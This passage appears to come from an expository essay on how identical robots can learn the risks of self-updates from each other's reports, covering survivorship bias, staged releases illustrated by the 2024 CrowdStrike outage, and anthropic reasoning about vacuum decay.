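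The figure of 300 survivals depends on every death appearing in the reports. Suppose 100 robots install a memory manager that crashes 40 of them and makes the other 60 a fifth faster. The owner scraps the crashed robots and deletes their records. A new robot that collects reports from every running machine will find 60 faster robots and no crashes. Using the rule of thumb, it will estimate the risk of a crash at below 5 per cent, when the real risk is 40 per cent.

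Jerker Denrell described this problem in business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers usually learn from companies that still exist. A risky practice may make some companies very successful and ruin others. Once the ruined ones have disappeared, the practice can look like a cause of success even if it brings no benefit on average.

Thomas gives the example of someone who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. He learns almost nothing about whether the diet protects the heart, because he would have found some such people even if it didn't. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it. Similarly, a fleet could register every robot before the robot installs a new manager, and investigate any that stop reporting. The new robot would then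 know that 40 of the 100 were missing, though it might still have to find out whether they had crashed or only lost their network connection.

Reports of success can also make an agent slow to respond to later warnings. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly near snakes. When they later watched a frightened monkey, they acquired less fear than usual, or none. The robot would react similarly, but more mildly. If it began by treating every crash rate as equally likely and then read 60 reports of success, it would need six reports of crashes before it refused a 10 per cent improvement. Responding this slowly is right if the 60 reports are a fair sample, but dangerous if the robots that crashed could never send theirs.

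### Waiting for another robot to go first

An agent that can learn from others has a reason to let them take the risk. Suppose a draft improves every robot's future value by 10 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a fault that would crash every robot that installs it. A robot that installs it at once can expect

0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045

times its present value, so a lone robot should go ahead. But if it can wait for another robot to try the draft and then copy only a success, it can expect

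0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.095.

Waiting is better unless the wait is so long that the lost improvement outweighs the danger avoided. If every robot reasons this way, none installs the draft and they all go without the improvement.

An owner who wants the whole fleet to do well would accept a much greater risk for the first trial. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, a successful draft would add as much value as 100 more robots, while a failed trial would destroy one. The trial is worth running unless the draft is more than 99 per cent likely to be fatal, although a lone robot should refuse it if that risk is above about 9 per cent.

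Robots that cared only about themselves could still agree to draw lots. Suppose the chance of a fatal fault is 20 per cent, too high for any of them to volunteer. Before the draw, each of the 1,000 robots has only a 0.02 per cent chance of dying in the trial and an 80 per cent chance of gaining a safe improvement. They should all prefer the draw to waiting forever. But after the draw, the chosen robot would do better to back out, so the agreement works only if someone can enforce it.

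### Robots that work under different conditions

Even a complete and honest record may come from robots that differ from the learner in a way that affects the risk. Suppose 300 robots have installed the new memory manager and all survived, but 290 of them work in cool aisles, and the manager is dangerous only when heat from the furnace changes a stored digit. A robot that works beside the furnace should count only the ten installations made in hot places. Ten survivals show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk is below about 26 per cent.

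The robot can select the right reports only if it suspects that heat matters. If it suspected every possible difference, it would find no other robot exactly like itself and would again have only itself to learn from. It could reduce this problem by giving most weight to robots that resemble it in ways that matter to the change, such as having the same memory chips and running at a similar temperature. The colour of a robot's casing probably makes no difference to its memory manager, and the robot can work this out without a trial by reasoning about how the manager works.

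### Identical agents that all change at once

Robots with the same hardware, program and surroundings give each other the best possible evidence, but they are also likely to share the same faults. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its attack-detection software, which runs deep inside Windows. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed the whole computer.

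Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, so someone had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. The first few hundred crashes were enough to reveal the fault, but by then most of the other computers had already installed the update.

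CrowdStrike's own review found that the company had tested this type of update in March and had since released several without trouble. Because of an error, its checking program approved the faulty update. The earlier successes were misleading because none of those updates had needed the missing 21st item.

The computers could have learned from each other if they had installed the update at different times. Engineers call this a staged release, and CrowdStrike announced after the failure that it would use one for such updates. A fleet of 1,000 robots might update one robot, then ten, then 100, then the rest, moving to the next stage only if every updated robot keeps running. If a draft immediately crashes any robot that installs it, the fleet loses one robot instead of 1,000.

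A fault that kills only 5 per cent of robots is harder to detect. There is a 57 per cent chance that the first 11 robots all survive, so the fault may well go unnoticed in the early stages. By the end of the third stage, 111 robots have installed the draft, and the chance that none has died is only 0.3 per cent. The fleet will have lost five or six robots on average, compared with 50 if every robot had installed the draft at once.

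Each stage has to last longer than the fault takes to appear. If the memory manager crashes a robot after a week and the stages are a day apart, the whole fleet will have installed it by the fourth day. The robot that was supposed to warn the rest will crash first, and the others will crash within the next few days.

A fleet could also run two different programs, so that a fault in one would leave half of the robots working, but each robot would then learn less from failures in the other half. Staging seems to protect better against changes the owner controls, since the robots can stay identical and learn from each other's trials. Running different programs is more useful against accidental changes, such as those caused by an unusually hot day, because nobody can schedule them for one robot at a time.

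### When one failure destroys all the others

Staging works only if the first robot's failure leaves the others running. Suppose all 1,000 robots charge from the same power network, and a fault in a new charging program could start a fire that burns down the warehouse. If the first robot to install the program starts such a fire, no robot will be left to learn from it. The fleet is then in the same position as a lone robot, so the owner should accept no more risk than a lone robot would.

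Such a fleet will also never find a fire in its records, no matter how many changes it has made. Physicists face an extreme version of this problem with vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy nearby planets and prevent new ones from forming. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators were unlikely to cause it, because cosmic rays had already produced more violent collisions without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues call this argument partly misleading, since nobody would be alive to notice if one of those collisions had caused vacuum decay here.

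Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on survival alone. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before decay could prevent it. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They estimated from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas argues that the absence of any decay in 13.7 billion years is itself good evidence, and that including it raises the figure to 4.5 billion.

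The robots have no such long history with a charging program that nobody has used. But the owner can limit how far a failure spreads. If one robot tries the program in a separate building with its own power supply, a fire there would destroy only that robot, and the other 999 would still be running when the report arrived.
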